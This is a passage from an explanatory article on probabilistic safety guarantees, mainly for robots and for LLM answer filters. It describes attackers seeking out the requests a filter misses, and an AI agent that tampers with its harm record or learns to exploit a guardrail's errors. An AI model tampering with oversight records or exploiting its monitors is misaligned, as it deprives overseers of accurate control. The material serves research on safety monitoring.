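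The method is most useful when harm is too rare for ordinary sampling to find. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers from Llama 3.2 3B to a question about robbing a bank. The tree search found some, and gave lower bounds on the probability of a harmful answer between about one in two billion and one in 750,000, depending on the sampling settings. A positive lower bound proves that the model can produce harm, and the search also returns the harmful answers, which developers can use in further training.

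However, the bound may be far below the true probability. For a similar prompt to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, about 9% of the sampled answers were harmful, with a standard statistical interval of 2.4% to 20.7% for the harm probability. The tree search gave a lower bound of about four in a billion, which is correct but would be too low by a factor of about 20 million if used as an estimate.

A lower bound can only prove that a system breaks a chance constraint, which it does if it exceeds r. Proving that a system meets the constraint requires an upper bound, and Nazeri and colleagues have one only from random samples. When none of the sampled answers was harmful, that upper bound was between 4% and 28%, too high to establish a limit of 1%. A partial tree could in principle give an upper bound too, by subtracting the total probability of its complete harmless answers from 1. Those answers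 would have to cover at least 99% of the probability to establish a 1% limit.

The bounds also depend on what counts as harm and on how the model samples. Most of the experiments counted an answer as harmful if it contained a word from a list, such as "gun" or "tunnel", so a refusal that mentioned a gun would count. For the bank prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduced the lower bound by a factor of more than 100 million, so a certificate obtained at one temperature doesn't apply to a service that runs at another.

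### From test prompts to users' prompts

A test set can also consist of prompts that nobody would send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) turns random numbers into 40-token prompts using a model's vocabulary. It then estimates how often a model's response reaches 20,000 tokens, since responses that long waste computing power. To measure rare cases, it raises the required length in stages and multiplies the conditional probabilities of getting from each stage to the next.

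For Nemotron Nano 9B, under the same definition of failure, the result was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from the vocabulary of a small Qwen model. Eshra and colleagues conclude that a model's failure probability exists only relative to a distribution of prompts. They present their figures as a common basis for comparing models, not as forecasts for actual use. Their results give some support for using them this way. For two newer models, switching between two sources of prompts changed one estimate by a factor of 56 but didn't change which model did better on either of the two behaviours they measured.

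Even for a fixed set of prompts, the share depends on which ones the denominator includes. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort was 0.034% of all prompts. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them, so the share was nearly four times as high among the prompts that reached the model.

To estimate what users will receive, a developer needs prompts like the ones they will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations from an earlier model's users, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each and let the new model write the next response. The share of bad responses estimates how often the new model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming,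 in which testers try to provoke failures.

Replaying conversations gives each kind of prompt roughly the weight it had in past use, which a hand-made test set can't do. But a replay can't include requests that people will make only once they learn what the new model can do, or attacks not yet invented. Eshra and colleagues add that replay is less precise when the behaviour is very rare. For the answer filter, a replay of 10,000 ordinary conversations would contain about 200 harmful candidates, and the classifier would miss about 10 of them. That is enough for a rough estimate of the harmful share of released answers, but the designer would need a separate collection of harmful answers to learn which kinds the classifier misses.

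## What guarantee remains when the probabilities are estimated from data?

If the designer repeats that replay with another 10,000 conversations, the classifier may miss 6 harmful answers, or 15, instead of 10. Any violation probability estimated from data varies in this way. A guarantee therefore needs two numbers: the limit on violations and the risk that the data are misleading.

### Threshold and confidence

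Suppose a designer tests a system on N independent cases and finds no violation. A system whose true violation probability is above r passes such a test with a probability below (1 − r)^N. If the designer makes N large enough to keep this at or below β, the claim that the violation probability is at most r has a confidence level of 1 − β. The number of cases needed is

N = ln β / ln(1 − r),

which is about 3/r for β = 5%.

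| Threshold r | Cases for 95% confidence | Cases for 99.9% | Cases for 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 | 1,146 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 | 11,508 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 | 115,124 |

Certifying a violation probability of at most one in 10,000 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. Lowering the threshold tenfold takes ten times as much data, but making β 5,000 times smaller takes less than four times as much.

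*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes β as the risk of drawing a "bad" set of samples. β is a property of the test, not of the system that passed. If a company submits 1,000 filters that are all just over the limit, about 50 of them will pass at 95% confidence even though they all break the limit.

When the sample is bad, nothing limits the violation probability. If both the data and the next case are treated as random, the overall probability of a violation is therefore only known to be at most r + β. With r = 0.01% and β = 5%, nearly all of that bound comes from β. Raising the confidence takes little extra data, so a designer who wants r to represent the whole risk should make β much smaller than r. Even then, the risk r remains, and *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that a guarantee covering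 only most cases can be undesirable in safety-critical applications, however high the confidence.

A strict test also rejects good systems. A system with a violation probability of 0.005%, half the limit, passes the 30,000-case test only 22% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a violation probability of about 1/28 of the limit. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,400 cases for the same confidence.

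The test cases must match the constraint. The designer tests unflagged answers to limit the probability of harm among them, and tests harmful answers to get a per-state guarantee.

### Why an optimizer picks underestimated risks

These sample sizes assume that the designer chose the system before seeing the data. Suppose the designer instead tries 100 versions of the filter on the same 500 answers and keeps the one with the fewest violations. If every version has a true violation probability of 2%, each should show about 10 violations. But if the versions err independently, the lowest count will typically be about 3, so the designer will estimate the risk at 0.6%. Choosing the lowest estimate creates this bias, even though each estimate was right on average before the choice. A pass/fail test has the same problem. If all 100 versions are exactly at the 1% limit, each has a 5% chance of passing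 the 299-case test, so at least one almost certainly passes.

An optimizer searches many candidate actions for the best one whose estimated risk is below r. An action that is actually too risky can pass this test only if the data underestimate its risk. The more candidates there are, the more likely the optimizer is to choose such an action.

Yang, Jiang and Lyu simulated a planner who supplies 50 or 100 distribution centres and wants at most a 10% probability of a shortage at any of them. One method used only the 2 to 18 past records from similar circumstances. Its plans met the limit on those records, but on fresh data they led to a shortage 85% to 96% of the time.

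The simplest remedy is to test the final choice on new data. Another is to divide β among the candidates, which the union bound justifies. Each of 100 versions of the filter then needs 757 cases without a failure instead of 299. The conservative testing of Kim and colleagues also corrects for reused data. For some problems, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much extra data the optimization requires.

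### The scenario approach

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, proposed a simple way to handle a chance constraint without knowing the distribution. The designer draws N states at random, called scenarios, and picks the cheapest decision that is safe in all of them. Write u_N for this decision, V(u_N) for its true violation probability, and d for the number of quantities that the optimizer sets. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

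Pr( V(u_N) > r ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) rⁱ (1 − r)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N, and the probability on the left is over the scenarios drawn. The right-hand side is the chance of seeing fewer than d violations in N trials when each has probability r. With d = 1 it is (1 − r)^N, as in the test without failures. Optimizing over d quantities therefore costs as much data as seeing d − 1 failures in a test of a decision fixed beforehand.

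This holds because at most d of the scenarios determine the solution of a convex problem. Removing any of the others does not change the solution, so the others test it almost as new samples would.

In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, 1,650 points are drawn from an unknown distribution in the plane, and the optimizer chooses three numbers that define the strip of smallest vertical width containing them all. Their formula bounds the probability β that the strip misses more than a fraction r of the distribution. At r = 1% it gives β ≈ 0.00001, so the strip almost certainly contains at least 99% of the distribution. An earlier bound gave 48.4 for the same probability, which is useless because every probability is at most 1. With ten numbers to choose instead of three, and the same r and β, the new formula requires 2,942 scenarios and the old one 8,675. Accepting 95% confidence (β = 0.05)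 would reduce the 2,942 to about 1,570. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

The corridor robot could use this method to learn a driving rule of the form u(o) = a + b·o. Each scenario is a recorded reading paired with the true distance, and the optimizer picks the a and b that give the longest average drive without a collision in any record. Since d = 2, 473 records are enough for r = 1% at 95% confidence, and neither the obstacle's position nor the sensor's error has to be normally distributed. Because each scenario includes both the reading and the distance, the result is an overall constraint, not a per-estimate one.

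The theorem requires that the safe decisions form a convex set for each state, and that the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution the system will face. Neural networks fail the convexity condition. Even if the theorem applied to them, they would need a very large number of scenarios. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) bounds the average violation probability by d/(N + 1), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of scenarios, so guaranteeing an average of at most 1% would take about 100 scenarios per weight.

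The basic method also becomes more cautious as data accumulate. A robot without a sensor has to stop at the nearest recorded obstacle. For the normal distribution used earlier, that is typically at 4.3 m with 299 records and at 2.4 m with 10,000, although the 1% limit on collision probability would allow 5.35 m. The remedy is to discard some scenarios and account for them in the formula. In a version stated by O'Sullivan and colleagues, the sum runs to k + d − 1 after k discards. With 10,000 records, the robot may ignore the nearest 83 and drive about 5.2 m, with 95% confidence that it meets the 1% limit. If it ignored the nearest 100, exactly 1% of the records, the true collision probability would exceed 1% about half the time.

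### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a safety margin. For the robot, the score of a run is the reading minus the true distance. The designer sorts N past scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank (N + 1)(1 − r), rounded up, as the margin to subtract from the next reading. If the next score comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin with probability at most r. This guarantee holds for any sensor and any estimator.

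At r = 1%, the robot needs only 99 scores, and its margin is the largest of them. With fewer, the required rank doesn't exist and the margin is infinite. The method needs 99 scores instead of 299 because its guarantee holds on average over the sets of scores the designer might have collected. In 37% of those sets the collision probability is above 1%, and in about 14% it is above 2%. A robot that calibrates once keeps the same set, and therefore the same collision probability. O'Sullivan and colleagues show that conformal prediction is equivalent to a scenario problem with one variable and some discards, so the binomial formula also gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the robot again needs 299 scores.

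The guarantee is also an average over inputs, so errors can often exceed the margin at distances where the sensor is poor. Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) stress in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction* that the probability is not conditional on the input. To get a guarantee for each state, here the vehicle's position, they calibrate separately at each point of a grid of positions and use the largest margin. For positions between grid points, they add (L₁L₂ + 1)ε to it, where ε is the grid spacing, L₁ limits how fast the sensor's output changes with position, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the sensor's output.

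The method was tested on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that navigates a corner using 64 noisy laser beams. A neural network estimates the car's position and heading, and the controller keeps the car safe for any true state within the margin of the estimate. With a target of 75%, 93 of 100 runs were safe, compared with 16 of 100 for a controller that treated the estimate as exact.

However, the 75% applies only between two updates of the controller. Over m intervals the guarantee falls to 0.75^m, which is 24% after five. By the paper's formula and settings, the car has to update about every 7 milliseconds, or more than 4,000 times in a 30-second run, so the guarantee for a whole run is practically zero. A 75% guarantee for the whole run would take almost 15,000 measurements at every grid point, but the entire calibration set had only 12,500. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the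 93 safe runs, though they are good evidence that the margin helps.

### Tests that can stop at any time

A designer who checks results as they come in can also be misled. Allowing no failures in 299 cases gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and so does allowing one failure in 473. But if the designer runs the first test and, when the filter doesn't pass, extends it to 473 cases and allows one failure, a filter with a failure rate of exactly 1% will pass 7.6% of the time. If the designer keeps extending the test this way, that filter will eventually pass.

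A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of bounds, one after each case, that are all correct together with a probability of at least 1 − β. One way to construct it is through a bet. To test whether a filter's violation probability is below 1%, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 0.999/0.99 after each safe answer and by 0.1 after each harmful one. If the true probability is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

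0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the bet is fair, and if the true probability is higher, the bet loses on average. A player with a fair bet has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the stake does reach 20, the designer can stop and claim at 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 1%.

Without failures, this takes 332 safe answers, only 33 more than the fixed test. Each harmful answer adds about 254 to the number of safe answers needed. The multipliers correspond to betting on a violation probability of 0.1%. Betting on zero would reduce the requirement to 299, but a single harmful answer would then reduce the stake to zero. The designer can repeat the calculation for other limits to get a bound after every case, as in Mohandas's method.

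### Every distribution near the data

Another approach is to require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in a set that resembles the data. Küçükyavuz and Jiang review two main kinds of set. One contains distributions with given moments, such as the mean and variance used earlier, and the other contains distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the sample. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The designer chooses a radius θ and plans for the worst distribution within that distance of the sample.

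For the robot without a sensor, the worst case moves the nearest obstacles even closer. If the records match the normal distribution, the nearest 1% of obstacles are 4.67 m away on average. Only that 1% has to move to push the collision probability past 1%, so a radius of θ shifts those obstacles by 100θ on average. A radius of 1 cm reduces the allowed drive to about 3.7 m, and a radius of 4 cm reduces it to about 0.7 m. With a smaller threshold, the same radius would reduce the allowed drive by more.

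If the true distribution lies within the chosen radius of the sample distribution with 95% confidence, any decision that meets the robust constraint also meets the true one with at least that confidence. This holds for all decisions at once, so it doesn't matter how many the optimizer compared. But with 1,000 records, the typical distance between the sample and the true distribution is about 8 cm, and a radius that large keeps the robot from moving at all. Reducing the distance to 1 cm takes about 65,000 records. Designers can instead choose a smaller radius by trying several on held-out data. The proof then no longer applies, but the decision may still be safe, because covering the true distribution is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

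### Conditioning with few similar records

A per-estimate constraint needs data about one particular estimate. Yang, Jiang and Lyu prove that data can't guarantee such a constraint for a continuous estimate without further assumptions. If a reading of exactly 10 m has probability zero, one can assign any distribution of obstacle positions to that reading without changing the joint distribution of readings and positions, so even unlimited data can't determine which distribution is correct. The earlier calculation for a 10 m reading worked only because the normal model gives similar readings similar posteriors.

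They therefore condition on a neighbourhood, such as all readings within γ of 10 m. If the violation probability changes by at most L per metre within it, the probability at 10 m is at most the neighbourhood's average plus Lγ. To be safe at 10 m, the designer has to enforce the stricter limit r − Lγ. For a drive of 7.92 m and 10,000 past runs, the numbers are:

| Readings within | Similar runs | Lγ |
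|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 36 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 m | 357 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 m | 1,770 | 3.1% |

The narrowest neighbourhood is the most relevant, but it has too few runs to certify a collision probability near 1%. In the widest, the allowance for differences between readings alone exceeds 1%. The middle one leaves a limit of about 0.7%. Certifying that limit would take about 420 runs without a collision, slightly more than the 10,000 past runs provide near this reading.

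The method combines the neighbourhood with a Wasserstein radius, which limits how far the worst-case distribution can be from the data. Within that limit, the worst case can move records into the neighbourhood, make outcomes worse, or do both. The designer must also know a lower bound on the neighbourhood's true probability. If the true distribution lies outside the radius with probability β₁ and the lower bound is wrong with probability β₂, the conditional limit holds with confidence at least 1 − β₁ − β₂.

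The hospital study used 159 days of records from ten locations for planning and another 52 days for testing. Three days ahead, the planner used forecasts to decide which on-call anaesthetists to send where and how much extra work to allow for. The probability that the workload at any location exceeded its capacity plus this allowance could be at most 10%.

| Method | Days with a failure, out of 52 | Planning cost per day |
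|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | 52 | $1,496 |
| Records from similar days only | 18 | $39,533 |
| All records | 9 | $51,285 |
| Similar days, robust | 3 | $91,517 |
| All records, robust | 2 | $87,730 |

Using only records from similar days doubled the number of failures because too few records remained. Protecting against nearby distributions sharply reduced failures with either set of records. The higher planning cost is mostly an allowance for work that might not arise, and actual operating costs differed little among the last four methods.

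It is less clear whether the forecasts helped the robust planner. It did slightly worse with them on the original data. Yang, Jiang and Lyu then raised the workload on days when the two busiest locations both had high forecasts. With this change, the robust plan that used similar days failed once and the one that used all records failed twice, a difference that could easily be chance. The 52 days were also too few to confirm that most plans met the 10% limit. With two failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 11.6%. Only the plan with a single failure had an upper bound below 10%, at 8.8%.

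### A cautious but plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound on the probability of harm that a guardrail could compute before each action of an AI agent. They start from a list of theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the data arise, and assume that one of them is true. Each theory assigns a probability of harm to the proposed action. The posterior average of these probabilities can be low even when the true theory predicts harm, if most of the posterior weight is on theories that assign it a low probability.

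Their guardrail instead uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Sort the theories by posterior weight, heaviest first, and keep a theory if its weight is at least a share α of the total weight of itself and all those before it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

Pr(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest Pr(harm | theory) among the theories kept,

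for every action and at all times.

The proof again uses a fair bet. One divided by the true theory's posterior weight never rises on average, so the chance that this weight ever falls below δ times its prior value is at most δ. As long as it doesn't, the weight stays above α, and since all the weights sum to at most 1, the true theory stays in the set.

Suppose three theories about a type of request give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 30%, and their posterior weights are 90%, 9% and 1%. The average is about 0.6%, so a filter with a 1% limit would release the answer. If each theory had a prior of one third and δ is 5%, α can be just under 1.7%. The third theory then drops out and the bound is 2%, so the filter withholds the answer. At δ = 2%, α has to be below 0.67%, so the third theory stays in and the bound rises to 30%. A small increase in confidence can therefore raise the bound sharply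 here, although it had little effect in the earlier tests.

The data needn't be independent or come from a fixed distribution, which suits an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. The other assumptions are demanding. The list of theories must be finite or countable and must contain the true one. The designer needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior to set α, and the posterior must be exact. The false confidence theorem doesn't apply here, because the true theory has a positive prior probability. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove that the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability eventually gives a valid bound, but the proof doesn't show how much data that takes.

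One test of the guardrails used a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds and dies if a reward is too high. The game's 1,024 possible reward patterns start out equally likely, so at δ = 5% the theorem requires an α below 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. At middling values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the plain posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. At high values, it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of harm. The bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guardrail was useful only at values of α for which the theorem guarantees little or nothing.

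### Changed conditions and attackers

Most of these guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the data. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) shows that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, a conformal bound rises from r to at most r + ρ. The same is true of the violation probability of any fixed decision, including a scenario solution. If a new kind of request replaces 5% of the filter's requests, a limit of 1% rises to 6% in the worst case. A limit of 0.01% rises to 5.01%, so the 30,000 cases needed to certify it then add little protection.

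Mild changes in conditions often do less damage. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrates a robot controller to abstain when its candidate actions look unsafe, with a 5% limit on violations. The median violation rate was 2.7% under the original conditions and between 3.8% and 4.4% under three changes, such as different objects. It rose to 8.7% when the noise exceeded the calibrated range. The paper recommends calibrating on a somewhat wider range of noise than the designer expects.

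A Wasserstein radius offers some protection, but not against large changes. In the transport simulation, Yang, Jiang and Lyu kept the plans fixed and raised all demand by 10%. The average probability of a shortage rose from 6.7% to 20% for the robust plans that used all records, and from 14.9% to 32.7% for those that used only similar records.

Deploying a system can change the distribution its data come from. For example, users learn which requests a new filter lets through and may change what they send. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that have this effect. Its basic guarantee covers the new decision under the distribution that the old decision produced, so a designer who deploys the new decision needs fresh samples.

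An attacker chooses requests deliberately instead of sampling them from a distribution the designer has tested. If a filter fails on one request in 10,000, the attacker looks for that request and sends it repeatedly, so a guarantee that averages over requests doesn't help. Nor does a per-state guarantee if a new disguise raises the classifier's miss rate. Betting can detect such a change if someone keeps checking released answers. A second bet, that the violation probability is 5% rather than 1%, multiplies the stake by 5 after each harmful answer and by 0.95/0.99 after each safe one. If an attack raises the rate to 5% as the bet starts, the stake reaches 20 after roughly 100 checked answers.

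Bengio and colleagues' bound can in principle cover an attack if one of the theories describes it. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Until the first tampering, the theory that an event is harmful and the theory that it is recorded as harmful fit the data equally well, so a cautious guardrail keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block it. In practice, though, a neural network would have to estimate the posteriors, and the theorem doesn't cover the network's errors. Training an agent to find rewarding actions that pass the guardrail is also a search through those errors, and Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit them.

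## How should the threshold be chosen, and what does it mean over many decisions?

A system that meets its threshold on every decision can still be almost certain to cause harm eventually, because small risks add up. If each decision has a violation probability of 0.1% and violations are independent, the probability of at least one violation in n decisions is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each decision has a 0.1% chance of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 decisions and 63% over 1,000. To keep that chance to 1% over 1,000 decisions, the designer needs a threshold r for which (1 − r)^1000 = 0.99. This makes r about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times stricter than 0.1%. Certifying that threshold at 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test cases without a failure.

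Violations often come in clusters rather than independently. Suppose the answer filter makes 1,000 decisions a day. On one day in 100, attackers use a disguise that causes violations in 10% of its decisions, and on the other days nothing goes wrong. The average violation probability is still 0.1%, or one violation a day. But the chance of any violation on a given day is now only 1%, and a bad day brings about 100 of them. A designer who assumed independence would have put the chance of more than ten in one day at about one in 100 million. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to fail together, because an attack that works on one copy works on all of them.

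If harms add up, as insults might, the designer should look at the average number of violations, which correlation between violations doesn't change. If the first violation prevents any further decisions, for instance by wrecking the robot, the chance of at least one violation matters more.

### Limits on a step, on a run and from every belief

A robot that makes a series of moves usually gets a new reading after each one. Its belief is the posterior distribution of the state given all its readings and moves so far. The designer can then apply the threshold r to different probabilities:

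| Limit | Probability that must be at most r |
|---|---|
| Per step | A violation at step t, judged from the start, for each t |
| Whole run | A violation at any step, judged from the start |
| From every belief | A violation at any later step, given the belief, for each belief the robot may reach |

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) describes the whole-run limit as arguably more meaningful for some tasks, since it directly bounds the probability of a collision during a drive. But this limit is harder to compute because it involves the probabilities of entire trajectories.

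A designer can limit the probability of failure over a whole mission to r by dividing r equally among the steps, but Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, object that this becomes very conservative on long missions. For example, if a robot misjudges the position of a wall it is driving beside, it may scrape the wall at 100 successive steps, and the per-step method counts the risk of that one mistake 100 times.

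The whole-run limit also has a weakness, because low risk after some readings can offset high risk after others. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a rover in a cave. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and tunnel B is certain to be clear. Rocks cause wheel damage of 10, and the expected damage may be at most 5, so the probability of driving over rocks may be at most 50%. Always taking tunnel A meets this limit at the start. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so a reading of "rocky" raises tunnel A's expected damage to 8. The best policy under the original limit still takes tunnel A, even though tunnel B is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

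If the rover applies the limit again after the reading, it switches to tunnel B and abandons the plan whose expected reward led it to wait for the reading. In a simplified version of the example, a rover that chose B from the start would have earned more on average. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, criticize planners that impose a limit only at the start for the same mismatch between what the robot expects to do and what it will do.

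A limit from every belief removes the mismatch, but the designer must still decide whether the threshold should depend on how many steps into the future the belief is. In their earlier paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had answered this question, and they used the same threshold at every depth. They also noted that a fixed threshold for the whole remaining trajectory becomes harder to meet as the planning horizon grows. Their constraint avoids this by checking each future belief separately, but the total risk then grows with the horizon. If violations are independent, a 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of at least one violation. Keeping the total risk fixed as the horizon grows requires the increasing strictness that they criticize.

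### How re-planning renews a spent allowance

Suppose a robot has ten deliveries to make, with a 1% limit on the probability of any collision. For each delivery it can take a safe route or a shortcut with a 1% chance of a collision. A plan with one shortcut, on the first delivery, just meets the limit. If the first delivery goes without a collision, the robot plans the other nine with a fresh 1% limit, and the new plan also starts with a shortcut. If this continues, the robot takes all ten shortcuts, and the probability of a collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, even though every plan met the limit when the robot made it. Requiring each plan to meet the limit from every belief the robot could reach doesn't prevent this, because each new plan already meets it from its own starting point onwards.

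To prevent this, the planner can deduct the risk already taken. If the first step has a collision probability of r₁ and the remaining steps have r₂, given that the first went well, the total is

r₁ + (1 − r₁) r₂.

To keep the total risk within r, the remaining steps may use at most (r − r₁)/(1 − r₁). One shortcut uses all the allowed risk, so the robot must then take the safe route nine times. If the first step had used 0.4%, about 0.602% would remain.

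Wang and Gros propose a rule that also works when the robot's situation changes unexpectedly. A new plan may replace the old one only if, from the present position, its probability of finishing safely is at least γ times that of the old plan. With γ = 1, re-planning never weakens the original guarantee. A smaller γ gives the planner more freedom, but each update multiplies the guarantee by γ, so 99 updates at γ = 0.9999 reduce it from 99% to about 98%. The robot can always satisfy the rule by keeping the old plan. But if it has skidded into a position from which the old plan is only 90% safe, the rule accepts a new plan that is also 90% safe. The guarantee still holds on average, because in other runs the robot reaches safer positions.

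It is debatable whether past risk should count at all. After one safe shortcut, the robot faces the same odds and the same possible loss on the next. A designer who weighed expected harm against benefit would therefore allow either every shortcut or none. A whole-run limit instead requires that at most one run in a hundred end in a collision, so its effect depends on what counts as a run. An operator who records the ten deliveries as ten separate runs is allowed to take all ten shortcuts. A limit per hour of operation or per year is harder to get around in this way.

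Recent methods are better at tracking risk across decisions. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) gives the robot a total risk allowance over its planning horizon, divides it among the steps ahead, and uses the estimated risk to decide when to re-plan. Its certificate covers a fixed plan but not the behaviour that results from repeated re-planning, which led to the ten shortcuts. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) includes the remaining safety budget in the state, so the same position with a different remaining budget counts as a different state.

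*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* uses a similar idea to compute violation probabilities. Suppose a robot may scrape the furniture at most three times in a run, and the probability of exceeding that cap must be at most 1%. For each time, position and number of scrapes left, the program keeps a table entry with the probability of eventually exceeding the cap. It computes each entry by averaging the entries for the situations that could come next. The robot can then drive more carefully when it has only one scrape left. The method rounds the starting budget down and each charge against it up, so rounding errors overstate the risk.

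### A limit over a moving window

Some systems have no natural end to a run. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, therefore constrain the probability Ψ that a robot stays safe throughout a window of future steps. The target is Ψ ≥ 1 − α. Their rule limits how fast Ψ may fall and, if it is already below the target, forces it to rise. In its least strict form, the rule requires that

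E(Ψ after the next action) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 1%, a robot whose current safety probability is 99.8% may take an action that lowers it to 99%. If the probability has dropped to 97%, the next action must bring it back to at least 99% on average.

In tests on two real manipulation tasks, Chen and colleagues report 65% fewer safety violations than existing methods and a 30% higher success rate. Neural networks learn to estimate the quantities in the rule from experience, and errors in those estimates can weaken the rule. The window also moves forward with the robot, so the rule allows the same risk again in each new window. If the windows are independent, a 1% risk in each window of 100 steps allows a 63% risk over 10,000 steps.

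### The threshold as a ratio of harm to benefit

A threshold also expresses a judgement about how bad a violation is. Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it is safe and a loss L if it is not, and doing nothing brings neither. If the violation probability is p, acting is worthwhile when (1 − p)B − pL ≥ 0, which means

p ≤ B / (B + L).

Setting the right-hand side equal to r gives L/B = (1 − r)/r. A threshold of 1% therefore implies that a violation is 99 times as bad as a safe action is good. At 5% the ratio is 19, and at 0.1% it is 999. A designer who finds the 1% threshold reasonable but the ratio of 99 unreasonable has to revise one of those judgments.

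Lowering r to keep the total risk constant also raises the implied ratio of harm to benefit. Limiting the chance of any violation in 1,000 decisions to 1% requires a threshold of about 10⁻⁵, which means weighting each harm about 100,000 times as heavily as the benefit. For a million decisions, the ratio would be about 100 million, although each decision is as useful and as dangerous as before. Such a ratio makes sense if the first violation also destroys the value of all later decisions. If harms and benefits add up across decisions, the number of decisions is no reason to change r.

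### The price of a small change in r

The formula B/(B + L) applies when the system makes each yes-or-no decision by comparing p with r. It doesn't apply to an overall constraint, which limits only the average. To find the ratio implied by an overall constraint, the designer can ask how many more useful answers the filter could release if r were slightly higher.

In the running example, 9,320 of the 10,000 candidate answers are unflagged, and 10 of those are harmful. The other 680 are flagged, and 190 of those are harmful. The filter releases unflagged answers first because they are less likely to be harmful.

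| Overall threshold r | Next answers to release | Harmless answers gained per extra harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Unflagged | 931 |
| 0.1% to 2% | Flagged | 2.6 |
| Above 2% | None left | 0 |

An overall limit of 1% thus implies that a harmful release is only 2.6 times as bad as a harmless release is good. If the 1% limit applies to each estimate instead, the implied ratio is 99. A designer who thinks the ratio is anywhere between 2.6 and 931, which includes 99, should set the overall limit at 0.1%.

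The number in the last column is a Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable cost J falls as r rises. If the problem is convex, the designer can remove the constraint, add λ × Pr(violation) to the cost, and still get the same best decision. λ is therefore the penalty that the threshold implicitly assigns to a violation.

For the robot without a sensor, J is minus the distance driven, and the longest allowed drive is 10 + 2Φ⁻¹(r) metres. The slope at r = 1% is about 75, so the robot gives up 0.75 m of driving to avoid one percentage point of collision probability. A designer who chooses r = 1% is therefore treating a collision as equal to a loss of 75 m of driving. The equivalent loss is 19 m at r = 5% and 594 m at r = 0.1%. A designer who doesn't know which threshold to choose may well be able to judge which of these distances is reasonable.

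*Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026) simulates a robot that can drive through a zone where it may come into contact with something, or take a longer way around. As the limit on the probability of contact fell from 30% to 2%, the average travel cost rose from 22.41 to 33.99. The algorithm, which adjusts the multiplier as it runs, met the limit on average over time, but at intermediate limits individual instances could exceed it. Because it could mix routes, it also achieved a travel cost of 25.49 where the best single policy within the limit had a travel cost of 29.35. This reduction is possible only if the limit applies to the average.

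### When the stakes vary

A fixed threshold uses the same ratio for every decision, but real requests differ in how much they can help or harm. The values in this table are invented:

| Request | Benefit if harmless | Loss if harmful | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude limerick | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Urgent first aid | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Instructions for growing a virus | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |

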